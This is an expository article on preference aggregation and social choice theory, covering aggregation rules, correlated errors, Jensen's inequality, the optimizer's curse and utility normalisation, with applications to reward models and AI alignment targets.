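# Nonlinear preference aggregation: how optimising combined preferences can give outcomes nobody endorsed

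## What combining preferences involves, and what it means that nobody endorsed the result

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one ranking, score or choice. Committees, electorates and government planners do it, and so do companies that train an AI model on many people's judgements. The field that studies it, social choice theory, goes back to the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and took its modern form in 1951 with the work of the American economist Kenneth Arrow. A reasonable-looking procedure, applied to reasonable preferences, can produce a result that none of the people consulted would endorse. Whether such a result is a mistake depends on what "endorse" means.

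### Outcomes, rankings and utilities

An outcome is anything the group might end up with, such as a candidate in office, a tax policy, or a chatbot's reply to a question. Each person ranks the outcomes from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and a profile is a list with one ranking per person. Arrow's procedures use only these rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts that he doubted it makes sense to add a magnitude in one person's mind to a magnitude in another's.

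Rankings don't show how much people care. To include this, economists use lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. If Ann ranks outcome A first and B last, with C and D in between, we can set her utility for A at 10 and for B at 0. We then offer her a choice between C for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.6, her utility for C is 6, since the lottery has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0. If it happens at 0.4 for D, her utility for D is 4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions can be assigned utilities such that they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility.

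The 10 and the 0 were arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 5 and add 20, A, C, D and B become 70, 50, 40 and 20. She would still make the same choices among lotteries, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm it is. The step from D to C is still a fifth of the step from B to A. But her preferences don't determine the size of the unit or the position of zero, so they give no way to compare her numbers with someone else's.

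Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, illustrate the difficulty of combining preferences with two Roman consuls of 59 BC, Caesar and Bibulus, who must agree on a policy x between 0 and 1. Caesar's utility is 1 − x and Bibulus's is √x, so both scales run from 0 to 1. If the policy moves from 0.2 to 0, Caesar gains 0.2 and Bibulus loses a little over 0.4. We can't tell from their preferences alone whether the gain outweighs the loss, because measuring Caesar's utility in a different unit would turn his 0.2 into 2 or 200. They argue that any theory of compromise has to compare utilities between people, which requires a common measure.

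### Rules, and the optimiser that applies them

A second person, Ben, likes B most and A least. We assume that someone has already put his utilities and Ann's on a common scale. The utilities, with Ann's first, are A (10, 0), B (0, 10), C (6, 6) and D (4, 4).

An aggregation rule turns such utilities, or the rankings behind them, into a collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a rule as a mapping from people's inputs to the group's output, so two procedures that always give the same output for the same inputs count as one rule. Some rules produce a full ranking and others only a winner.

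A linear rule scores an outcome by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with weights fixed in advance. With equal weights, C wins with 12, against 10 for A, 10 for B and 8 for D. If Ann's utilities count double, A wins with 20, against 18 for C. Writing Ann's utilities on a scale from 0 to 20 has the same effect, so anyone who defends a set of weights must also defend a scale.

All other rules are nonlinear. One scores an outcome by the utility of the worst-off person, and another by the product of everyone's utilities. A prioritarian rule shrinks high utilities before adding them, for instance by taking square roots, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. A head count scores an outcome only by how many people's utilities clear a threshold, here set at 7.

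| Outcome | Ann, Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product | Sum of square roots | People at 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 1 |
| B | 0, 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 1 |
| C | 6, 6 | 12 | 6 | 36 | 4.9 | 0 |
| D | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4.0 | 0 |

These rules require different comparisons between people. The sum requires comparable gains, so one more unit for Ann must matter as much as one more for Ben. The minimum requires comparable levels, so Ann at 6 must be as well off as Ben at 6. The head count requires only knowing which side of the line each person falls on. The choice of scale still affects the result under the minimum, as the example of the two consuls shows. Echenique and Núñez score a policy for each man by the share of all possible policies that he likes no better than that one. Caesar's score is then 1 − x and Bibulus's is x, so the minimum rule selects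 x = 0.5, where the smaller score is highest. With the utilities they started from, the same rule would select a policy of about 0.38.

An optimiser is whatever then selects the outcome with the highest score. It can be a returning officer with a tally sheet or, in AI training, an algorithm that adjusts the model to earn high scores from a reward model. A reward model is a learned function that gives every possible response a numerical rating, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes it. An optimiser uses only the top of the ranking, so a flaw lower down can stay hidden. In the table, the sum ranks D last, while the minimum, the product and the sum of square roots all rank it second, above A and B. This makes no difference while C is available, but if C is removed, those three nonlinear rules select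 D.

### Three ways for nobody to have endorsed an outcome

C wins even though Ann would rather have A and Ben would rather have B, but being nobody's first choice is no objection to it. *Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) gives an everyday example in which one partner ranks an Italian restaurant over an English one over a Chinese one, and the other has the opposite ranking. These rankings alone don't determine whether they should settle for the English restaurant, which both rank second. Suppose each partner's favourite has a utility of 1 and their last choice 0, and let t₁ and t₂ be their utilities for the English restaurant. With equal weights, either partner's favourite has a total utility of 1 + 0 = 1, so the compromise is better when t₁ + t₂ is more than 1 and worse when it is less.

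Lotteries give the same dividing line without comparing the partners. Suppose they go Italian with probability q and Chinese otherwise. The first partner's expected utility is q and the second's is 1 − q. Both prefer this lottery to the English restaurant if q is greater than t₁ and 1 − q is greater than t₂. Such a q exists exactly when t₁ + t₂ is less than 1. On this scale, C has t₁ = t₂ = 0.6 and D has t₁ = t₂ = 0.4. So C is a compromise worth making. D is also a middle option that treats Ann and Ben alike, but both would do better with a suitable lottery.

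An outcome is acceptable to nobody when it falls below every person's threshold. If Ann and Ben both set their threshold at 7, C is unacceptable to both, even though it has the highest sum. Approval ballots collect this kind of judgement. Each voter marks the options they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. With thresholds at 7, A and B would get one mark each and C would get none. With thresholds at 5, C would get two marks and win.

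The utilities do not include the threshold. A utility of 6 for C means that Ann would take C over a coin toss between A and B, and she can do so while calling C unacceptable. How serious the complaint is depends on what else is available. No outcome here gives both people 7, so if they turn C down, either one of them ends up at 0 or they have to find a new option. Sometimes people need not choose together. Conitzer and colleagues point out that diners who disagree sharply can go to different restaurants. If an outcome is acceptable to nobody, that is a reason to look for more options, but it does not show that the rule chose badly among the ones it had.

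D is unanimously rejected, meaning that everyone prefers the same available alternative to it. That alternative is C or, if C is unavailable, a coin toss between A and B, which gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 5 each, compared with 4 from D. C is not unanimously rejected, because although Ann would rather have A and Ben would rather have B, no lottery suits both of them better than C. Every lottery over the four outcomes has an expected total utility of at most 12, so none can give both people more than the 6 they each get from C.

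Only an outcome that everyone rejects is a failure by everyone's own standards. We can establish this without comparing Ann's utility with Ben's, weighing one against the other or setting a threshold, because each of them judges the outcome by their own preferences. Economists call such an outcome Pareto dominated. Arrow required that under any acceptable procedure the group must prefer one option to another whenever every member does. He thought this condition was "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

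Some have still debated the condition. The economist Amartya Sen showed that it can conflict with leaving each person the last word on some private matters. The case against D without C also rests on a lottery, which requires somebody willing and able to toss the coin, and many institutions are not. Both people prefer the lottery to D before the toss (ex ante), but after it (ex post) one of them has 0 and would rather have D. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, tied the choice between adding utilities and equalising them to this question of timing. The best-known argument for adding them, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, also relies on judging lotteries before anyone knows how they turn out.

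### The decisions, in order

Anyone who combines preferences has to decide what to combine, what scale, rule and data to use, and how to test the result.

Combining preferences requires choosing which options to list and which attitude towards them to count. The list alone can decide the winner. In a case that Conitzer and colleagues describe, 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. The Chinese restaurant's two floors are then listed as separate options. Its supporters split, 26 per cent for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent under a rule that counts only first places. The choice of attitude also matters. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the preferences people report may be a poor guide to their welfare, to what they value or to what is morally acceptable. If they are right, an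 outcome can be bad even if it passes every test of unanimity.

The next step is to choose a scale. For Ann and Ben, the numbers ran from 0 for the worst outcome to 10 for the best, which looks even-handed. But when two people each get their favourite dinner, this scale also treats the one content with cheap food as no better off than the one satisfied only by caviar.

The voting rule can determine the winner even when the options and ballots are settled. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, X, Y and Z, in which each option wins under a different rule. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option a voter places below it, makes Z the winner with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is Z,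 and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts with the majority verdict on each pair. These verdicts form a cycle (X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X), so the rule drops the narrowest one, X over Y, and Y wins.

All of this assumes that the recorded preferences are accurate. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, describes a smart pantry that records its owner eating Doritos whenever they are there and infers a preference for Doritos, when the owner eats them out of habit and would rather have something healthier. People also misreport on purpose. Suppose three evaluators rate a chatbot's reply from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls to 4, which is closer to his honest rating. The median would stay at 6. Changing the rule cannot always prevent misreporting. Börgers and Postl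 proved that if only the partners themselves know how much they like the compromise, and any value between 0 and 1 is possible, no rule both gives them an incentive to report honestly and always picks the efficient restaurant. In their numerical results, the loss under the best rules that do keep people honest was surprisingly small.

Testing the result requires the individual preferences as well as the combined score. Ann and Ben would both prefer a coin toss between A and B to getting D, but only their separate utilities show this, not D's minimum of 4. The test also has to vary which outcomes are available. With all four available, the minimum and the sum both select C, so the test would find no difference between them. Without C, A and B tie for the highest sum, while the minimum selects D.

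## Checking whether disagreements average out

Many methods of combining preferences rely on individual differences cancelling out when enough people take part. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that they do in *The Social Contract* (1762). In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, he distinguishes the will of all, which is the sum of what individuals privately want, from the general will, which concerns only the common interest. He wrote that the general will is what remains after taking away from these private wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another".

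A simple model of the idea splits each citizen's wish into a common part and a private part. If three citizens want to spend 130, 90 and 80 on a harbour wall, we can read their wishes as a common 100 with private deviations of +30, −10 and −20. The deviations add up to zero, so the average is 100. Rousseau's conditions were that citizens have adequate information and do not form factions, since there would then be only as many votes as factions. If factions did exist, he wanted them to be numerous and equal.

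Scholars disagree about what the deviations are. Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, treat votes as fallible judgements about the common good and apply Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time with 101 voters and more than 99.9 per cent with 1,001. Jeremy Waldron points out in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) that the theorem also works in reverse, so if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong.

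In the same exchange, David Estlund objects that members of a faction answer a different question, namely what is good for the faction, so there is no common judgement to pool. Bovens and Beisbart (2007), in *Factions in Rousseau's du contrat social and federal representation*, find the jury-theorem reading tempting but inconsistent with Rousseau's text. In the harbour example, the arithmetic is the same whether +30 reflects one citizen's mistake about the cost of a wall or his interest as the owner of a warehouse behind it.

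### The miracle of aggregation

In the early 1990s political scientists used a similar argument to defend opinion polls against the evidence that most people know little about politics. Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, credits its fullest versions to Philip Converse and to Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro. They argued that poorly informed people answer more or less at random, so their answers offset one another and the total reflects the views of the informed. This offsetting matters because political knowledge varies widely. In a 1992 American survey that Althaus analysed, the best-informed quarter averaged 15.6 correct answers to 18 factual questions, and the worst-informed quarter averaged 2.5.

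The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, illustrates this "miracle of aggregation" with an electorate in which 99 per cent of voters choose at random. If the remaining 1 per cent all back the better candidate, they give her a lead of 10,000 among a million voters. The random votes typically give one side or the other a lead of about 1,000, so she is almost certain to win. Among a thousand voters, the 1 per cent give her a lead of only 10, while the typical chance lead is about 31, so she wins a little over 60 per cent of the time.

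Caplan accepts the arithmetic but rejects the premise, arguing that voters' errors about economics are systematic. People underrate markets and trade with foreigners, confuse prosperity with employment, and think the economy is doing worse than it is. Even a slight lean is enough to make the miracle fail. In the electorate of a million, if the uninformed 99 per cent split 51 to 49 for the worse candidate, her lead of 19,800 among them outweighs the 10,000 votes from the informed. Adding voters makes the wrong result more certain. In his *Reply to My Critics* (2006), in Cato Unbound, he conceded that there are plenty of areas where the miracle probably works. He also reports that when 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was off by one pound. Whether errors offset one another therefore has to be checked topic by topic.

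Even purely random errors can reverse a majority if some groups make more of them. Suppose 60 people prefer X and 40 prefer Y. The 40 follow politics and all say Y. Of the 60, only 12 know which policy suits them, and the other 48 answer at random, 24 each way. The poll then shows 64 for Y and 36 for X. Althaus raises this kind of concern, stressing that political knowledge is unevenly distributed as well as scarce. He also found that adding random error to people's true answers shifts both percentages and averages. For example, on a scale from 1 to 7, someone whose true answer is 7 can only err downwards.

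### Errors that people share

Let each person's reported utility for an option be m + e, where m is the correct value and e is an error. For the errors to cancel, they must first of all average zero, which rules out Caplan's biases. Let s² be the variance of each error, so that s is its typical size, and let r be the average correlation between two people's errors. The variance of the average over n people contains n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², all divided by n². This simplifies to

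s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

When errors are independent (r = 0), the variance of the average is s²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. But if r is positive, the variance never falls below rs². The table gives the standard deviation of the average when s = 1.

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

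At a correlation of r = 0.1, a million people are hardly better than a hundred. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same formula as an effective number of independent voters, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters. In decision analysis, Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

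The usual margin of error doesn't include shared error, because it is calculated from the spread of answers within one survey, and a shared error moves all the answers together without changing their spread. In the bottom right-hand case, the pollster would calculate a standard error of about 0.001 when the real one is 0.32. To detect the shared error, she needs information from outside the survey, such as the true answer to a similar question or a second survey with different sources of error.

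Whether disagreements average out depends on the average correlation over all pairs of people, so strong local influence can be harmless. Suppose a million people live in villages of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 between people in the same village and none between villages. The average is still accurate to about 0.007. If the same million belong to ten parties of 100,000, with the same correlation inside each, the figure is 0.22. Rousseau's preference for many small factions over a few large ones fits this arithmetic, though he may have had other reasons for it. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a general version of this result for questions with a correct answer. Under mild conditions, a suitable voting rule finds the answer in a very large population as long as the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero.

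When everyone depends on the same few sources, that condition fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) summarise their jury theorem for this case as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The problem also affects committees of AI agents, which may share a component of judgement. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models this component as a common random factor and finds that the majority's error rate stays above zero however large the committee is. No rule that uses only the votes removes the remaining error. In a model of that form with normally distributed factors, if each agent is right 70 per cent of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.25, the majority can't be right more than about 85 per cent of the time.

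### A curved rule turns spread into bias

So far we have averaged the errors directly. A prioritarian rule takes the square root of each person's utility before averaging. Suppose an outcome puts half the people at 64 and half at 144. Their average utility is 104, and the average of the square roots is (8 + 12)/2 = 10. If everyone were at 104, the average square root would be about 10.2. This gap stays the same however many people there are, as long as half are at each level.

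This is a case of Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. If a function f bends downwards, as the square root does, the average of f over a group is never higher than f at the group's average. If it bends upwards, the average is never lower. To estimate the gap, we write a person's utility as m + e and approximate the curve near m:

f(m + e) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)e + f″(m)e²/2.

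When we average over everyone, the middle term disappears because its positive and negative values cancel. The last term doesn't cancel, because it contains e², which is never negative. The average of e² is the variance s², so the result is approximately f(m) + f″(m)s²/2. In the example, s is 40 and f″(104) is about −0.000236, so the correction is −0.19. This gives 10.01, close to the exact value of 10.

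If people really do end up at 64 and 144, the lower score is intended. The rule treats the outcome as no better than one with everyone at 100, so it would give up 4 units of average utility for equality. If the spread comes from faulty measurement, the lower score is a bias. Suppose option F would put everyone at 104, but each person's rating is off by 40, up or down with equal chance. Option E would put everyone at 102, and its ratings are exact. The rule scores E at 10.10 and F at 10.00. It therefore selects E, which is unanimously rejected because everyone would be better off with F. Asking more people only makes this selection more certain, whereas a plain average would almost certainly select F once 10,000 people had answered.

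The remedy here is to ask the same people again and average each person's ratings before taking the root. With four independent ratings per person, F's score rises to about 10.15 and F wins. Taking the root of the group's average would also remove the error, but the rule would no longer give priority to the worse off.

It therefore matters whether the nonlinear step comes before or after the averaging. Majority rule, the Borda count and the median are all nonlinear, but Pivato shows that each can be written as a function of the average vote. Errors in the votes can cancel before that function is applied, although a small remaining error can still change a close result. Counting the people whose utility clears a threshold applies the nonlinear step before averaging. If everyone is truly at 6 and errors have a standard deviation of 1, about 16 per cent of people will appear to clear a threshold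 of 7, whatever the size of the group. The logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in value into a chance of being chosen, is also applied before averaging. It bends upwards in one half and downwards in the other, so spread can bias the result in either direction.

### What selecting the highest score adds

An optimiser introduces another error even when the rule is a plain average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when the estimate for every option is right on average, the estimate for the top-ranked option is still too high on average, because options with positive errors are more likely to rank first. For example, if three options all have a true value of 0 and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

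Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that picking the option with the highest estimate can't lead to underrating it on average. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is at most as high. So the winner is overrated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose error is zero on average.

| Options, all equally good | Average overrating of the winner | Upper bound √(2 ln k) |
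|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The figures are multiples of σ, the standard deviation of each option's estimate. The upper bound for k options, σ√(2 ln k), follows from Jensen's inequality. Let M be the largest of the k errors and λ any positive number. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, exp(λ × the average of M) is at most the average of exp(λM). That is at most the sum of the averages of exp(λe) over all k errors e, which for normal errors is k·exp(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the average of M is at most (ln k)/λ + λσ²/2. This bound is smallest when λ = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k). The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent.

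When the score is an average over people, σ is s√(r + (1 − r)/n), so selection magnifies the errors people share. Take 1,000 options, a million people and s = 1. With independent errors, the winner is overrated by at most 0.004. With a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors about the same option, the bound is about 1.2. If the good options differ by much less than that, the optimiser largely selects options that people collectively overrate. An error that raises every option's score equally, such as one caused by a general good mood, doesn't change the choice. Smith and Winkler accordingly expect positive correlation between the options' estimates to reduce the overrating.

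The overrating shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their article gave an average overrating of 0.22, which they corrected to 0.54 the next year (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The optimiser selects the best of the three 73 per cent of the time.

If all estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, although its expected value should be lowered. When reliability varies, the best choice can change. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which lowers high estimates more when they are less reliable. Suppose options typically score 5, with a standard deviation of 1. A few people rate one option at 9, with a standard error of 2, and many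 people rate another at 8, with a standard error of 0.5. The adjusted scores are 5.8 and 7.4, so the second option now ranks higher. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. Past decisions may supply one, but a new kind of option may have no good source for it.

The minimum rule has a similar problem in reverse, because it selects the lowest of many noisy readings. If ten people each have a true value of 6 and errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the lowest reading averages 4.5. With a million people, it averages about 1.1. Adding participants makes a plain average more accurate and leaves the square-root bias unchanged, but it makes the minimum less accurate.

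### Mistakes and real disagreement

The ox had one weight, so guesses above and below it were both wrong, and averaging them improved the estimate because the errors cancelled. Outcome A gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, and neither number is a mistake. Their average is 5, the same as for an outcome that gives both of them 5, so the average doesn't show that Ben gets his worst result under A.

Strong preferences that cancel out can also look like indifference. Suppose a thousand people gain 5 from a proposal and a thousand lose 5. The total is zero, as it would be if nobody cared, so one more person with a mild preference decides the outcome. That would be a sensible way to break a tie if nobody else cared, but when two thousand people care a lot, it would be better to look for a third option, such as C in the example of Ann and Ben, which gave each of them 6.

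We can partly separate mistakes from disagreement by asking the same people twice. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the covariance between people's first and second answers measures the real differences between them. For example, if the answers to each survey have a variance of 4 and the covariance is 3, three quarters of the variance is stable and one quarter is error. The stable part can still contain mistakes, since somebody who misunderstands tariffs in March will probably misunderstand them in June. To address this, Althaus compares surveyed opinion with estimates of what people would say if they were fully informed. He concludes that collective preferences sometimes represent something like the will of the people but frequently do not.

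### Known bounds and open questions

For a plain average, the correlation formula is exact. If the rule applies a curve after averaging, and the curve's slope is never steeper than L, the result is off by at most Ls√(r + (1 − r)/n) on average. If the rule applies a curve f before averaging, the expected bias doesn't depend on correlation, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This bias lies between s²/2 times the smallest value of f″ and s²/2 times the largest.

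Correlation does affect how far such a result varies around its biased value, but the correlation r between the original errors can be a misleading guide to this. Suppose everyone's true rating is 104, and a survey firm records ratings exactly on half of all occasions. On the other half it is careless, and each rating is off by 40 in a random direction. Any two people's errors are uncorrelated, so with enough people the plain average settles at 104 every time. The average square root settles at 10.0 on careless occasions and at 10.2 on exact ones, however many people answer, because the firm's carelessness affects all the ratings at once and shifts their average square root but not their plain average. This can't happen if the errors are jointly normal, since no transformation of the individual ratings can strengthen the correlation between two people's errors.

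The pairwise correlations between voters, even with each voter's accuracy, don't determine how often a majority vote will be right. For example, three voters choosing between two options might each be right half the time, with no correlation between any two. If they vote independently, the majority is right half the time. If the first two vote independently and the third is wrong exactly when they agree, the majority is right three quarters of the time. If the third is instead wrong exactly when they disagree, the majority is right only a quarter of the time. Every pair is uncorrelated in all three cases. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) traces the general point to Serguei Kaniovski, who stressed in 2010 that individual competence and pairwise correlation don't determine the joint pattern of votes. The same review describes conditions, found by other researchers, under which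 correlated majorities remain reliable.

Without any assumption about dependence, the best guarantee can be very weak. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study a decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are related. With two states of the world and two actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff uses one source and ignores the rest. In more complex problems it uses several, but the number it needs has a limit that depends only on the decision. Claiming that a larger poll is safer therefore requires knowing something about how people's errors are related.

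Pivato's theorem covers many voting rules, but it applies to very large populations and assumes there is a correct answer, so a committee can't use it to work out how many members are enough or what to do about real disagreement. Estlund noted in 1989 that nobody had thoroughly studied whether factions that decide by majority internally make the whole group more or less reliable. Faction members may judge better, but the group effectively has fewer voters. For a finite group, a curved rule and an optimiser with many options, a practical bound would have to rest on data that an organiser can collect. The example of the three voters shows that pairwise correlations alone aren't enough, and it remains open which further measurements would make the bound tight enough to use.

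## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Even if a survey recorded everyone's utilities without error, we would still have to choose a unit for each person before adding them up. The unit works as a weight, as it did when we put Ann's utilities on a scale from 0 to 20. The position of zero doesn't change how the outcomes rank, since adding 20 to all of Ann's utilities raises every outcome's total by 20.

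Normalisation fixes the unit by giving everyone's utilities the same spread. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which gives them a variance of 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare these methods with several others and tentatively favour variance normalisation. They mainly study one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the same mathematics applies to a group of people, with the number of voters who hold each set of preferences replacing the degree of belief in each theory.

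A normalisation may be a claim of fact, that best and worst outcomes really do matter as much to one person as to another. It may be a rule of fairness, which stops someone from dominating even if their preferences really are enormously strong. Or it may be a convention for reaching agreement when there is no fact to discover. Evidence that one person cares more than another would refute the claim of fact but not the rule of fairness.

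### Weights that move with the list

A normalised sum scores an outcome x by adding up uᵢ(x)/sᵢ, where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility for x and sᵢ is the spread of their utilities over the listed options. The weights 1/sᵢ depend on the utilities themselves, whereas a linear rule fixes its weights in advance. If Ann's utility for her favourite rises from 10 to 20, her range doubles, and the step from D to C shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 of that range. This halves her weight in the choice between C and D, although her utilities for those two options haven't changed.

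The list of options also affects the weights. With A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (6, 6) on the list, C scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 under range normalisation and B scores 1. If we remove A, Ann's utilities run from 0 to 6 and Ben's from 6 to 10. B and C then score 1 each, so C beats B only if A is on the list, even though A wouldn't have won.

When only two options remain, every such method gives each person who isn't indifferent the same gap between them, so adding up the utilities gives the same result as a majority vote. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors use this to construct a cycle. In a version with ten people, four give X, Y and Z the utilities 0, 1 and 2, three give them 2, 0 and 1, and three give them 1, 2 and 0. If we normalise separately for each pair, Y beats X by 7 to 3, Z beats Y by 7 to 3, and X beats Z by 6 to 4. Normalising once over all three options removes the cycle, and Z wins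 with 5.5, against 5 for Y and 4.5 for X.

They therefore recommend normalising over all the choices that might ever arise, each weighted by its probability. This also allows some decisions to matter more to Ann and others more to Ben. However, people rarely know where an option falls among everything they might ever face. The authors accept this drawback because they want a standard of correctness, which need not be easy to apply. A group also has to agree on one set of probabilities for everybody.

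### What equal say could mean

Amartya Sen objected that range normalisation is only one of several symmetrical schemes. We could just as well set each person's worst option at 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. But suppose there are 100 options, one person loves one of them, another person hates one, and each is indifferent among the other 99. Sen's alternative puts a gap of 1 between the loved option and the rest, but a gap of only 1/99 between the hated option and the rest. Range and variance normalisation each give both people the same gap.

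Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors argue against range normalisation with the example of Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99 per cent sure of a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones, and gives the other 1 per cent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the second theory as the whole distance between those extremes is on the first, so she must not lie. Similarly, when people's utilities are combined, one person who sorts all outcomes into good and bad can outvote a thousand others who each stand to lose a two-thousandth of their range.

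Variance normalisation reduces that person's influence. If someone likes a share q of the options equally and dislikes the rest equally, the gap between their normalised utilities for a liked and a disliked option is 1/√(q(1 − q)). The gap is smallest, at 2, when they like half the options, and it grows as q moves towards 0 or 1.

There are two formal arguments for equalising variance. In one, a person's utilities for n options are a point in n-dimensional space. Someone indifferent between all the options has no influence, so we can measure a person's influence by the distance from their point to the nearest point of complete indifference. Equalising the ordinary straight-line distance equalises the variance. But the same argument leads to range normalisation if distance means the largest deviation on any one option, and to equalising the average distance from the median if it means the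 sum of the absolute deviations.

The other argument adds a tiny extra weight for one person to a population whose wishes are unknown, then calculates how much this improves the decision, on average, by that person's own standards. Under certain assumptions, including that no option is more likely than another to be popular, only variance normalisation makes the improvement the same for everyone. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, we should instead equalise people's average utility gaps between two options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by one of their collaborators, acknowledges that the search for a method that is clearly best in a certain sense failed.

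### Bob, who wants exactly one thing

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg (2025) applies variance normalisation to an AI that maximises the sum of everybody's utilities. In his example, Bob gives one option the highest utility and every other option the lowest.

If there are N options and Bob gives one a utility of 1 and the rest 0, his utilities have mean 1/N and variance (N − 1)/N². Dividing by the standard deviation turns his gap of 1 into N/√(N − 1), which is about √N when N is large. The same division gives someone who likes half the options a gap of 2. So Bob outvotes about √N/2 such people, even if they all agree on an alternative and put his option among the worst. He outvotes 500 people when there are a million options, and eight billion when there are about 2.6 × 10²⁰.

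Cederborg notes that the same problem affects the methods that equalise the average gap between two options or the average distance from the median. By the same arithmetic, the problem is much worse for these methods.

| What the method equalises | Opponents Bob can match | With a million options |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | √N/2 | 500 |
| Average gap between two options | N/4 | 250,000 |
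| Average distance from the median | N/2 | 500,000 |

Variance normalisation does little harm in a committee with ten options, since Bob's gap is 3.3 and two opponents are enough to defeat him. It becomes dangerous when the list of options is long. Cederborg's options include designs for a successor AI in which each person's delegate gets anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Two delegates alone allow about 10⁴⁰ such designs. He argues that ordinary people find a great many of these designs close to the best and a great many close to the worst, because small changes to a good or bad world hardly matter to them. Bob's influence therefore depends on his caring about details that everyone else ignores, and it grows as the list distinguishes between more designs.

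Bob does have an equal say in the formal argument's sense, which uses the average squared gap in utility between two options picked at random. For him, the two options differ with a probability of about 2/N, and the squared gap is then about N, so the average is 2. For a person who likes half the options, the probability is 1/2 and the squared gap is 4, which also averages 2. But an optimiser searches the whole list for the highest total, rather than choosing between random pairs, and finds the one option on which Bob's weight is concentrated.

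If the utilities come from what people report, people can gain influence by lying. With 100 options, someone who likes half of them can raise the gap between their normalised utilities for liked and disliked options from 2 to about 10 by claiming to like only one. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, people can benefit from lying under any normalisation that avoids unanimously rejected outcomes and doesn't make one person a dictator. Under any such normalisation, adding a losing option can also change the result.

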